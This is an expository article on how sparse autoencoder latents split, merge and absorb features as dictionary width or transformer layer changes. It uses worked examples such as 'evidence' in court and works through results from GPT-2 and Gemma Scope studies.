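# Feature splitting across transformer layers and across dictionary sizes

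## Features, dictionary width and layer depth

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study what happens inside language models. An SAE is a small neural network that takes the list of numbers a language model holds at some point in its processing and rebuilds it from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Many entries respond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a programming language. Feature splitting occurs when one broad entry in one dictionary matches several narrower entries in another. The two dictionaries may come from the same place in the model and differ only in size, or they may come from different layers, the successive stages through which the model processes text. When the layers differ, it is often hard to tell whether the model or the dictionaries produced the split.

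*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model from OpenAI. One entry in the dictionary for layer 2 responds to the word "evidence" in text about court cases, economics and science, while the dictionary for layer 4 has an entry for evidence in court. A shorter account by the same team, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, describes the early entry as one that "specializes" into later ones. This can be read as the model starting with a general notion of evidence and making it more specific in later layers.

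That picture is right only if the model's activations at layer 2 don't distinguish court evidence from scientific evidence, or do so only weakly, and one of the two layers between the dictionaries adds the distinction by drawing on the surrounding words. Alternatively, the distinction may already be present at layer 2, and the layer 2 dictionary happens to cover both kinds of evidence with one entry while the layer 4 dictionary uses several. In that case, the model did nothing to the concept of evidence between the dictionaries.

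### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up for that token, to which some models, GPT-2 among them, add a vector for the position. Each layer then makes two additions. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is at each position without looking at the others. If x(t) is the vector that enters layer t, the vector that enters the next layer is

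x(t+1) = x(t) + attention output + MLP output

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, describe the order of these steps in the usual kind of transformer. Attention works from a rescaled copy of x(t). The MLP works from a rescaled copy of the sum of x(t) and the attention output, so it can respond to context that attention has just fetched. Both add their output to x(t) without overwriting it, so the residual stream at any layer is the embedding plus every attention and MLP output so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel, because whatever a layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them deletes it by adding its negative.

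The sum is also why one layer usually changes the vector only a little. Csordás and colleagues point out that, at the start of training, the rescaling gives all attention and MLP outputs the same expected length, while the stream they are added to keeps growing from layer to layer. If, as a simplification, the embedding and every output had length 1 and were all perpendicular to one another, the stream after twelve layers would be the sum of 25 vectors and have length 5. A thirteenth layer would add two more, with a combined length of about 1.4. The cosine between the vector before and after that layer (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) would be 5/√27, or about 0.96. Training can offset the growth by enlarging the weights of later layers, although weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this.

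Dictionaries trained at adjacent layers therefore describe mostly the same material, so some of the differences between them plausibly have little to do with the layer in between. Other differences may reflect what that layer adds. In the simplified example, the added vector is more than a quarter as long as the vector it is added to, which is easily large enough to carry a new distinction between kinds of evidence.

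The embedding for "evidence" is the same in a trial report as in a laboratory report, and only attention can bring in information from the surrounding words. If the model distinguishes the two uses, it must therefore start to do so at some layer. It is uncertain whether a split between two dictionaries marks that layer.

Some recent models don't use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream of several parallel vectors, which a matrix mixes each time a layer's output joins them. In *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain a different scheme, used in Kimi K3, in which each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with weights that depend on their content. The DeepSeek design still carries information forward, at least roughly, because the later layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly pass each parallel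 vector on separately, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). GPT-2 and the Gemma 2 models, which much SAE research uses, have the plain sum.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a residual stream vector rarely mean anything by themselves. One common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The network can do this by giving features overlapping directions, which causes little trouble as long as only a few features are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to separate these features. It has many more dictionary entries than the vector has dimensions, and it is trained to use only a few of them at a time.

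The calculation has two steps. For an input vector x, the encoder computes a list of n activations,

f = σ(E x + b)

where E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset and σ is an activation function that sets most of the list to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where c is another learned offset and each dᵢ is a learned direction in the same space as x. Each of the n entries is a latent. It consists of an encoder part, which determines when it fires (when fᵢ is above zero) and how strongly, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it contributes to the reconstruction when it does.

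In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimizes a loss of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the activations. The coefficient λ weights the penalty against the error, so a higher λ gives sparser activations and a worse reconstruction. The directions dᵢ have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. Other designs obtain sparsity through σ. A TopK function keeps the k largest activations and zeroes the rest, and a JumpReLU function zeroes any activation below a threshold learned for each latent.

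Two numbers describe the resulting dictionary. Its width, n, is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents wide on vectors of 512 numbers, and the GPT-2 dictionaries with the "evidence" latents have 24,576 latents at each layer. A TopK design fixes L0 directly, while an L1 penalty controls it indirectly through λ. Both width and L0 are settings that researchers choose for the SAE, not properties of the language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes the choice of dictionary size as subjective.

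### Latents and features

Discussing feature splitting requires a distinction between latents and features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) reserves "latent" for the learned component of the SAE, encoder and decoder together, and "feature" for a property of the model's own representations or behavior that a latent may capture. A latent can match a feature closely, cover part of one or blend several. Researchers can inspect latents directly but have to infer the features, which, as Shi and colleagues note, are usually unknown in a trained network. Much of the literature calls the latents features. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) uses the two terms interchangeably, and Balcells and colleagues write of "SAE features" throughout.

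The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few or small activations, but it has no term for features, so quite different dictionaries can do equally well. Suvorikova and colleagues model this with an idealized case. Suppose that the model represents the word "evidence" with a single direction d, at a strength z that varies from token to token. One dictionary has a single latent for it, which fires at strength z whenever the word appears. A second dictionary has two latents that share the direction d, one firing only in legal text and the other only elsewhere. Exactly one of the two fires each time the word appears, again at strength z, so the reconstruction, the L1 penalty and L0 are the same as for the first dictionary. The second dictionary uses an extra latent without changing the loss. Comparing the two dictionaries shows a split, even though the model has only one direction for "evidence"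 in both cases.

In the two-latent dictionary, a latent can fire selectively in legal text only if the vector x already carries some sign that the text is legal, because x is the encoder's only input. That sign may lie in another direction, such as one that represents legal writing in general. Narrow latents are therefore fairly good evidence that a distinction is present at their layer. Their absence is much weaker evidence that the distinction is missing, because a dictionary can cover both sides of it with one latent or express it through a combination of other latents. The "evidence" case relies on the absence of narrow latents at layer 2.

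It is an open question whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues raise this question and take no side. The question about splitting makes sense under either view because it doesn't require a final list of features. It requires only that a layer either did or did not change the information in the residual stream in a way that bears on the distinction between the split features.

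### Splitting by width and by depth

Dictionaries vary in width and in the layer they are trained on, so they can be arranged in a table with layers along one side and widths along the other. Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 models, is a real collection with this structure, and includes residual stream dictionaries of about 16,000 and about 65,000 latents. The table below is invented and shows only the latents that concern two small regions of meaning.

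| | Layer t | Layer t+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 latents | "evidence"; the spelling "colour"; the spelling "color" | "evidence" in court; "evidence" in science; "colour" in either spelling |
| 65,000 latents | "evidence" in court; "evidence" in science; the spelling "colour"; the spelling "color" | "evidence" from witnesses; "evidence" from documents; "evidence" in science; "colour" in either spelling |

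Width-wise splitting is the change down a column. One latent of a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents of a larger dictionary trained at the same layer, as "evidence" does in the layer t column. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a mathematics latent that splits into latents for algebra, geometry and so on.

In depth-wise splitting, which runs along a row, one latent at a layer corresponds to several narrower latents in the dictionary of a later layer, usually the next. "Evidence" in the top row splits this way. In depth-wise merging, several latents at one layer correspond to a single broader latent at a later layer, as the two spellings of "colour" do. For either kind of splitting, the broad latent is called the parent and the narrower ones its children. Ideally, each child fires only where the parent fires, and together the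 children cover everything the parent covered.

When a wider SAE replaces a narrower one at the same layer, the model, text and activation vectors stay the same, so any splitting comes from the SAE rather than the model. Moving to the next layer at the same width changes the vectors, because a layer has added its outputs to the residual stream. It usually changes the SAE as well. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) explains that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection for a Llama model, consist of separate SAEs for each layer and for the attention and MLP parts within it. Each SAE is trained separately, so latent 500 at one layer need not correspond to latent 500 at the next. Even two dictionaries with 16,000 latents each can use them to represent different things.

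In the invented table, the wider dictionary at layer t already has both of the narrower "evidence" latents, so the distinction was in the vectors before the layer ran. Someone who had only the top row would see "evidence" split between the two layers and might wrongly attribute the split to the layer. The two spellings have separate latents in both dictionaries at layer t and share one in both at layer t+1. A change in the model is the more likely explanation for this, although two widths are too few to settle it.

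Whether two latents "correspond" under these definitions also depends on the measure used. Researchers may match latents by how often they fire on the same tokens or by how closely their decoder directions agree, and the two measures can disagree. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical directions yet never fire together, or perpendicular directions yet always fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct their input perfectly. A match by either measure also does not establish that the earlier latent causes the later one. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) make this point about similarity measures in general in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*.

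### Why the difference matters

Researchers train SAEs largely to explain how a model arrives at its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that they commonly interpret latents as features the model uses in its computation, and therefore call a network of linked latents a feature circuit. Under this interpretation, a split across layers is treated as a step in the computation. The "evidence" latents would suggest that GPT-2 small separates legal from other evidence between layers 2 and 4. A researcher might then search those two layers for the attention that brings in the legal context, and would expect the distinction to disappear when that attention is switched off. If the distinction was already present at layer 2, the researcher is searching the wrong layers, and the explanation includes a step the model never performed.

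Merges carry a similar risk, because a broad latent at a later layer can make it look as if the model has discarded a distinction that the residual stream still holds. Conversely, attributing every split to the dictionaries leaves real computation out of the explanation. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a model for safety-relevant features as a possible use of this kind of decomposition. Anyone building such a monitor has to choose a layer, and misreading a split could lead them to choose a later one than they need.

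## How dictionary width splits and merges features

Width-wise splitting comes from the SAE's training loss. Narrow latents can lower either the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty, and they can lower the penalty even when the model represents two properties separately.

### Why the loss favors composite latents

Suppose a model represents the word "evidence" with a direction e and legal writing with a direction c (for "court"). The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. When the word appears in a trial report, the dictionary has to reconstruct the vector e + c, ignoring the decoder's offset.

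A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs the vector e + c exactly if both latents fire at strength 1. The activations add up to 2, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. A composite latent that points along e + c can give the same reconstruction by itself. Decoder directions have length 1, so the composite's direction is (e + c)/√2 and it has to fire at strength √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ.

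Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *C²R* for any pair of strengths z₁ and z₂. The sparsity penalty is z₁ + z₂ for two separate latents and √(z₁² + z₂²) for one composite, so the composite's penalty is smaller whenever both strengths are above zero. A TopK dictionary benefits too, because one active latent replaces two and leaves room for another within the limit of k. A composite can form even if the model doesn't treat evidence in court as a concept of its own, as long as the two properties occur together often enough. But a composite fits only one ratio of z₁ to z₂, so if the ratio varies, either some error remains or the dictionary needs several composites.

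The composite also requires an extra latent, since e and c still need their own for tokens where only one of them is present. With λ = 0.1, assigning a spare latent to a missing feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by about 0.90 on each token where that feature occurs. Assigning it to the composite lowers the loss by about 0.056 on each token where e and c coincide, so the composite would have to fire about 16 times as often to be the better use. Training should therefore favor composites mainly in wide dictionaries, where the features still missing are rare.

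The same preference for splitting appears when sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of active latents per token. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, consider two features, A and B, that are either on or off. A occurs on a fraction p(A) of tokens, B on p(B), and both together on p(AB). With one latent for each feature, L0 is p(A) + p(B). If the dictionary instead has separate latents for "A and B", "A without B" and "B without A", only one fires at a time, so L0 drops to p(A) + p(B) − p(AB) with the same reconstruction. Splitting therefore lowers L0 whenever A and B sometimes occur together.

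To decide when such a split is worth having, Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length, the number of bits it takes to communicate which latents fire. For a latent that fires on a fraction p of tokens, the average per token is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Splitting features A and B into three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, reduces the description length if H(p(A) − p(AB)) + H(p(B) − p(AB)) + H(p(AB)) is less than H(p(A)) + H(p(B)). Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they coincide on 1%, and the split lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If they coincide on 5%, the split lowers L0 to 0.15 and the description length to 0.859 bits. The criterion therefore accepts a composite only when its parts are clearly correlated. It tests how compactly the latents describe the activations,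 so a composite can pass even if the model never uses the combination.

Description length also includes the extra bits needed to identify latents in a wider dictionary, which L0 doesn't measure. For latents that fire at varying strengths, Ayonrinde and colleagues give an upper limit of L0 × (B + log₂ n) bits per token, where B is the number of bits for each activation and n is the width. By this formula, a published GPT-2 dictionary with about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs at most 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the vector directly takes 5,376 bits, although the dictionary loses some of the information. A dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but identifying the entry would take about 2,000 bits.

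The description-length criterion was tested on SAEs for images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset, and the narrowest had latents that resembled small fragments of digits. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, which several digits share.

### How far splitting can go

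Bricken and colleagues gave the first account of feature splitting in 2023. They studied a model with only one layer, so every split they saw came from widening the dictionary. In their 512-latent dictionary, one latent fires on all text in base64, an encoding that represents arbitrary data with letters, digits and a few symbols. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents cover the same text. One fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary text.

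The digit and letter latents also differ in their effects. The digit latent gives much less support to another digit as the next token, because the tokenizer would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. The model therefore uses the distinction between digits and letters when it predicts, which the narrow dictionary's broad base64 latent had hidden.

Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing from one dictionary width to the next and found that latents could merge as well as split, so splits don't always form a tree. For example, a wide dictionary might have a latent for "the" in machine learning texts, which is related both to a broader latent for "the" and to one for machine learning. They concluded that the "correct" number of latents might matter less than it seems, since a narrow dictionary could summarize a wider one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical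 Units of Analysis* recounts that they also suggested a wide enough dictionary might find the model's true features.

Later theory suggests that splitting is unlikely to have a natural stopping point. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies an idealized problem with no encoder, where the latent activations for each vector can take whatever values minimize the loss. If the dictionary is wide enough, one optimal solution has a separate latent for every activation vector in the training data, a result Dorrell credits to Bach and colleagues (2008). The reasoning extends the example of e and c. If two latents with different directions fire on a vector, a single latent pointing in that vector's direction would reconstruct it equally well with a smaller L1 penalty. When the number of latents is unlimited, every vector can have its own.

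The number of useful latents can be much smaller than the number of datapoints. Dorrell shows that this number depends on how many rays are needed to reach the data, where a ray is a straight line running outward from the decoder's offset. Datapoints on the same ray can share a latent without increasing the loss. If the vectors for "evidence" differed only in their strength along e, splitting them would never reduce the loss, however wide the dictionary. But real activations also reflect the subject, the grammar and the position of a word, so most of them presumably lie on separate rays.

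A trained SAE has to compute its activations with a simple encoder, which can't isolate every datapoint. The theorem therefore describes what the loss rewards more than what any real dictionary contains. But it does mean that a feature splitting at greater width isn't evidence that the wider dictionary is closer to the model's own features.

### Blurred features or composites

A width-wise split has two common interpretations. On the blurring account, the narrow latents correspond to the model's true features, and a small dictionary covers several of them with one latent because it has too few latents to represent each separately. On the composite account, the true features are simpler, and a large dictionary adds latents for frequent combinations of them. The base64 latents fit the blurring account well. "Evidence" in court fits the composite account if the model represents it only as e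 + c.

Researchers have interpreted the same latents both as real features and as undesirable splitting. In narrow dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found latents that fire on every occurrence of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. They found this odd because the model could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which, without using its MLP. Wider dictionaries had many latents for P in different contexts, each with different effects on the output, so they concluded that these were the real features and that the narrow dictionary had merged them. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite the dozens of P latents as an example of undesirable splitting, which uses up the dictionary without explaining more.

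The two accounts can be distinguished by comparing latents across dictionary widths. If small dictionaries blur features together, each narrow latent in a large dictionary should resemble one broad latent in a small dictionary. If large dictionaries combine features, a narrow latent should resemble several broad ones, and its direction should decompose into their directions.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests this with SAE stitching, a method that moves latents from one SAE into another and measures the change in reconstruction error. The main experiments use eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. For each pair of dictionaries, the method matches every latent in the larger one to the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity to that direction is below 0.7. The rest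 are reconstruction latents, which should mostly repeat what the smaller dictionary already captures.

An earlier post about the same method, by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for adding each latent of the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one:

| Similarity to the nearest latent | Adding it lowers the error | Adding it raises the error |
|---|---|---|
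| 0.7 or less (657 latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (879 latents) | 281 | 598 |

About 43% of the latents in the larger dictionary are novel by this measure, and nearly all of them improve the smaller dictionary when added to it. One fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the smaller dictionary concerns words like "suggest" and "note", and the similarity between the two is only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents lowers the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. These latents have no parent in the smaller dictionary, so one has to check that a narrow latent has a parent before concluding that a broad latent has split.

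Most reconstruction latents raise the error when added to the smaller dictionary, because it then represents the same information twice. If they replace their counterparts instead, the error stays about the same or falls slightly on average, and L0 falls. Some reconstruction latents closely resemble several latents in the smaller dictionary, which the composite account predicts and the blurring account does not.

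The threshold of 0.7, which Bussmann and Leask describe as somewhat arbitrary, affects how many composites the method can detect. An equal mix of two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, just enough to count as similar. With three directions the cosine similarity is only 0.577, so the composite would count as novel although it contains nothing new. The error measurements help catch this mistake, because adding a combination of parts that the dictionary already represents should raise the error. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raise it. By the same test, the 281 similar latents that lower the error presumably also contain something new.

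A second method decomposes latents with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes one with 2,304 meta-latents, trained on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, that uses about four meta-latents for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. In a test of such breakdowns, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

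The meta-latents also resemble ordinary latents from a small dictionary. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction worsened only slightly. Much of the wide dictionary therefore consists of combinations of features that a narrow one already represents.

However, the meta-SAE explains only 55.47% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be error in the meta-SAE, or something particular to Einstein that isn't the sum of more general properties. We can't tell which from the directions alone, because a dedicated Einstein feature might well lie close to the model's features for science and fame, and its direction would then partly break down in the same way. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity penalty, so it has the same bias toward convenient combinations as any other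 SAE.

The results support a mixture of explanations. Small dictionaries miss some information entirely, many of the latents that large ones add are composites, and the base64 example shows that blurring also occurs. The width at which a split appears doesn't show which of these caused it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* concludes that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and leaves open whether such a list exists. The experiments cover two fairly small models and no very wide dictionaries.

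### Absorption

The composite for e + c needed an additional latent because both properties also occur separately. If one property never occurs without the other, the dictionary can form a composite without adding one. Chanin and colleagues call the result absorption.

In their example, the property of starting with S is the parent, since it holds whenever the word is "short", and the word "short" is the child. Let p be the direction for starting with S and q the direction for everything specific to "short", so the vector for the word contains p + q. Ideally, a latent for p and a latent for q would both fire. But q never appears without p, so the child latent can point along p + q and reconstruct the vector alone. The parent latent then does not fire on "short", only on other words that start with S. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active latent instead of two.

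The resulting parent latent looks like a detector for words that start with S, and nearly all the words it fires on do. The S words it misses are hard to notice because they appear only as missing activations. Both the model and the dictionary still contain the information, since the child latent supplies p whenever "short" appears.

Training can reach this state gradually. Jin and colleagues describe a child latent that has taken over a fraction α of the parent's part in the child's cases. If z₁ is the strength of the parent property and z₂ that of the child's specific part, the activations add up to

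(1 − α)z₁ + √((αz₁)² + z₂²)

With both strengths at 1, the L1 penalty is 2 when α is 0, about 1.62 when α is 0.5 and 1.41 when α is 1. Every small increase in α lowers the penalty, so absorption can happen gradually. If the sparsity measure is instead the number of active latents, it falls only when α reaches 1 and the parent latent stops activating.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a setting where they knew the true features. They built vectors from four perpendicular directions, one present in 25% of cases and the others in 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing when both were present, and the latent for the rarer feature pointed along the sum of both. L0 is 0.40 if every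 latent fires for its own feature, and absorption lowers it to 0.35. The two independent features were unaffected.

Dorrell concludes more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only while another is active, unless the two point in the same direction. A latent for dogs and a latent for labradors therefore can't coexist if the dog latent fires on every labrador. The dictionary can have one latent for each breed, which is splitting, or it can have a latent for labradors and another for all other dogs, which is absorption. On this view, absorption is a split in which one child latent covers whatever the others don't and looks like the parent.

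Dorrell tested about 3,700 frequently active latents from a GPT-2 small dictionary for layer 8 and found no pair that broke the rule on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs did break it on French and German text and on computer code. For instance, a latent for French loan words in English fires widely on French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent fires. Whether one latent looks like the parent of another can therefore depend on the text used for the comparison.

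Absorption also becomes more common as dictionaries grow. In experiments on the first letters of words, Chanin and colleagues measured higher rates in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. This makes sense because a wider dictionary has more latents for specific words, and each can take over some of the broad latent's cases. If enough of them do, the broad latent may have few cases left, and absorption becomes hard to distinguish from an ordinary split.

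### Feature hedging

A narrow dictionary can have the opposite problem and mix separate but correlated features into one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this feature hedging, and Shi and colleagues list it with splitting and absorption among the known failures of SAEs.

For example, suppose a dictionary has a latent for the word "evidence", with direction e, but none for legal writing, with direction c. Legal writing is present at strength 1 on 50% of the tokens where "evidence" appears and on 10% of all other tokens. The decoder's offset can supply the average for the other tokens, which is 0.1c. The average on "evidence" tokens is 0.5c, so to minimize the squared error, the "evidence" latent should supply the missing 0.4c by pointing along e + 0.4c.

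On "evidence" tokens, the average squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.25, while the L1 penalty rises by only about 0.08λ. The latent still fires on exactly the same tokens, so a researcher who looks only at where it fires would see a clean "evidence" latent. But it now adds some legal writing to every sentence about laboratory evidence, and too little to every trial report. Hedging depends on the correlation between legal writing and the word "evidence", because if legal writing were equally common with and without the word, the offset would supply the whole average and no mixing would occur.

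Absorption results from the sparsity penalty, whereas hedging results from the reconstruction error and a shortage of latents. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Once a wider dictionary has a latent for legal writing, the "evidence" latent no longer has to represent part of that feature, but there are also more narrow latents that can absorb cases belonging to broad ones.

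Hedging adds another kind of split as the dictionary widens. The mixed latent along e + 0.4c has a cosine of 0.93 with e and 0.37 with c, and a wider dictionary can replace it with two latents, one along e and one along c. The wide dictionary then has the simpler features, whereas in the composite example the narrow one did.

### Continuous quantities

Some properties, such as a date, an angle or a position in a line of text, can vary gradually, and a model may represent each as a curve or surface in the residual stream. Michaud and colleagues (2025) call such a shape a feature manifold and examine its role in how SAEs scale with width. A latent has a single fixed direction, so a dictionary needs several latents to cover the curve, each handling one stretch of it.

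A circle makes a simple example. Suppose that the vectors lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the decoder's offset and that the latents point at evenly spaced places on it. If the two nearest latents can fire together, they rebuild every point exactly, and additional tiles only lower the L1 penalty. If only one latent can fire, additional tiles lower the reconstruction error:

| Latents on the circle | Average sum of activations, two firing | Average squared error, one firing |
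|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 0.013 |

Every doubling of the dictionary brings some gain, but less than the one before. In Dorrell's terms, each point on the circle lies on its own ray, so no finite number of latents can cover the circle exactly. The boundaries between tiles depend on the dictionary, and the model may not have any corresponding categories. Neither the blurring nor the composite account describes this well, because there is no correct set of narrow features to find, and the broad latent isn't one of several simpler ingredients.

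The days of the week are an intermediate case. In the discussion below their post, Bussmann and Leask report that one weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary splits into latents for single days in the 49,152-latent one, which also has some latents for several days. The broad latent's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions, as expected if the small dictionary combines them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* cites earlier work in which a group of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the weekdays as a cycle. But a week has only seven days, so splitting can end with one latent for each, which isn't possible for a quantity that varies smoothly.

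### Nested and tree-structured dictionaries

Since the loss causes much of the splitting and absorption, a different loss should change them. Jin and colleagues add a penalty computed over a batch of tokens. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared activations over the batch, then adds these values for pairs of latents with similar directions. Suppose "evidence" appears at strength 1 on 200 tokens, half of them in legal text. A single latent contributes √200, or about 14. Two latents with the same direction that cover 100 tokens each contribute 10 + 10 = 20. The ordinary L1 penalty is the same in both cases, but the new penalty is lower for the single latent. Jin and colleagues report that it reduces both splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction.

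Another approach is to train broad and narrow latents together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025, in which a small group of latents has to rebuild the input by itself, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. This penalizes absorption. If the latent for "short" is not in the smallest group, that group can rebuild the word's first letter only if its "starts with S" latent also fires on "short". The smallest group is itself a narrow dictionary, though, so it should still be prone to hedging. Jin and colleagues note that the nesting makes the reconstruction less accurate.

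A nested SAE can have both broad and narrow latents, but it doesn't specify which narrow latents belong under which broad ones. Researchers usually infer this from activations, treating one latent as another's parent if it nearly always fires when the other does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that this method produces false pairs. One latent for GPT-2 small has no recognizable meaning but fires on about 20% of tokens, so it counts as the parent of many unrelated latents that fire only when it does. Another responds to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning" but also fires very weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those words counts as its child.

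To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues add a second condition. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to predict when the child latent fires. The probe's weights give a direction for the child's concept, and both latents' decoder directions must align with it. Under this condition, two latents for more specific expressions of time qualify as children of the time latent, but the political latent does not.

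The Tree SAE builds parent and child latents into the dictionary. A child can fire only if its parent does, and the loss trains the upper levels to reconstruct the input without the lower ones. Training periodically moves inactive children to other parents. In tests on layer 5 of GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had substantially more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka or plain TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and both did better than TopK.

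The Tree SAE results are good evidence that suitable training can produce coherent parent and child features. They are weaker evidence that the model itself organizes its concepts in a tree, because the Tree SAE's design enforces one of the two conditions and its loss encourages the other. Some of the pairs it assigns still fail the second condition, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the rigid structure leaves many latents that never fire.

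In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (June 2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues compared six kinds of SAE, using representations of images instead of text. They linked latents by how often one fires when the other does, and tested whether the links behaved like a hierarchy. For example, a child should be more specific than its parent, and strong evidence for the child should come with strong evidence for the parent.

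An ordinary TopK SAE grouped latents by meaning fairly well. About a third of its latents formed groups in which the children were similar to one another and mostly more specific than the parent. But most hierarchies had only two levels. In tests with the image model CLIP, a Matryoshka variant that nests sparsity levels instead of dictionary sizes was the exception, with 1,147 latents at the third level or deeper. The TopK SAE had 80, and the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes had 2.

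The activations were less convincing. Even when a parent and child feature both fired, the parent was often weaker when the child was stronger, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. The Matryoshka designs reduced complete absorption but still showed soft absorption. Building a tree into the architecture doesn't guarantee a hierarchy of concepts. An SAE with a fixed tree of parents and children did worst on meaning, because its children were usually no more specific than their parents.

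Some of the groups reflect the underlying model. In CLIP, which was trained on images and captions together, a latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which share a word more than they look alike. The problems with activations were similar in three quite different image models, so Grandien and colleagues attributed them to how SAEs are trained. Grandien and colleagues linked latents based on co-firing, which Cao and colleagues found insufficient for language models. However, Grandien and colleagues also removed latents with unusually many links and found similar trends with another similarity measure. How far the results carry over to text is uncertain.

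## How a transformer layer splits and merges features

A layer changes the residual stream only by adding the outputs of its attention and its MLP. These additions can bring in new information, combine existing information, or change only the strength or direction of existing content. Any of these changes can make a broad latent split in the next layer's dictionary, but not all of them mean that the model has refined a concept.

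### Adding context and computing a conjunction

Suppose again that e is the direction for the word "evidence" and c is the direction for legal writing, and that they are perpendicular and each have length 1. Before any attention has run, the vector at the position of "evidence" contains e and nothing about the rest of the text. An attention head compares that position with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. If words like "judge" and "jury" carry c, the head can add c at the position of "evidence". The vector there becomes e + c in a trial report and remains e in a laboratory report.

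The MLP can't look at other positions, but it can respond to a combination of properties at its own. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe the simplest neuron that does this for two properties that are each either present or absent. Applied to the example, its output is

ReLU(e·x + c·x − 1)

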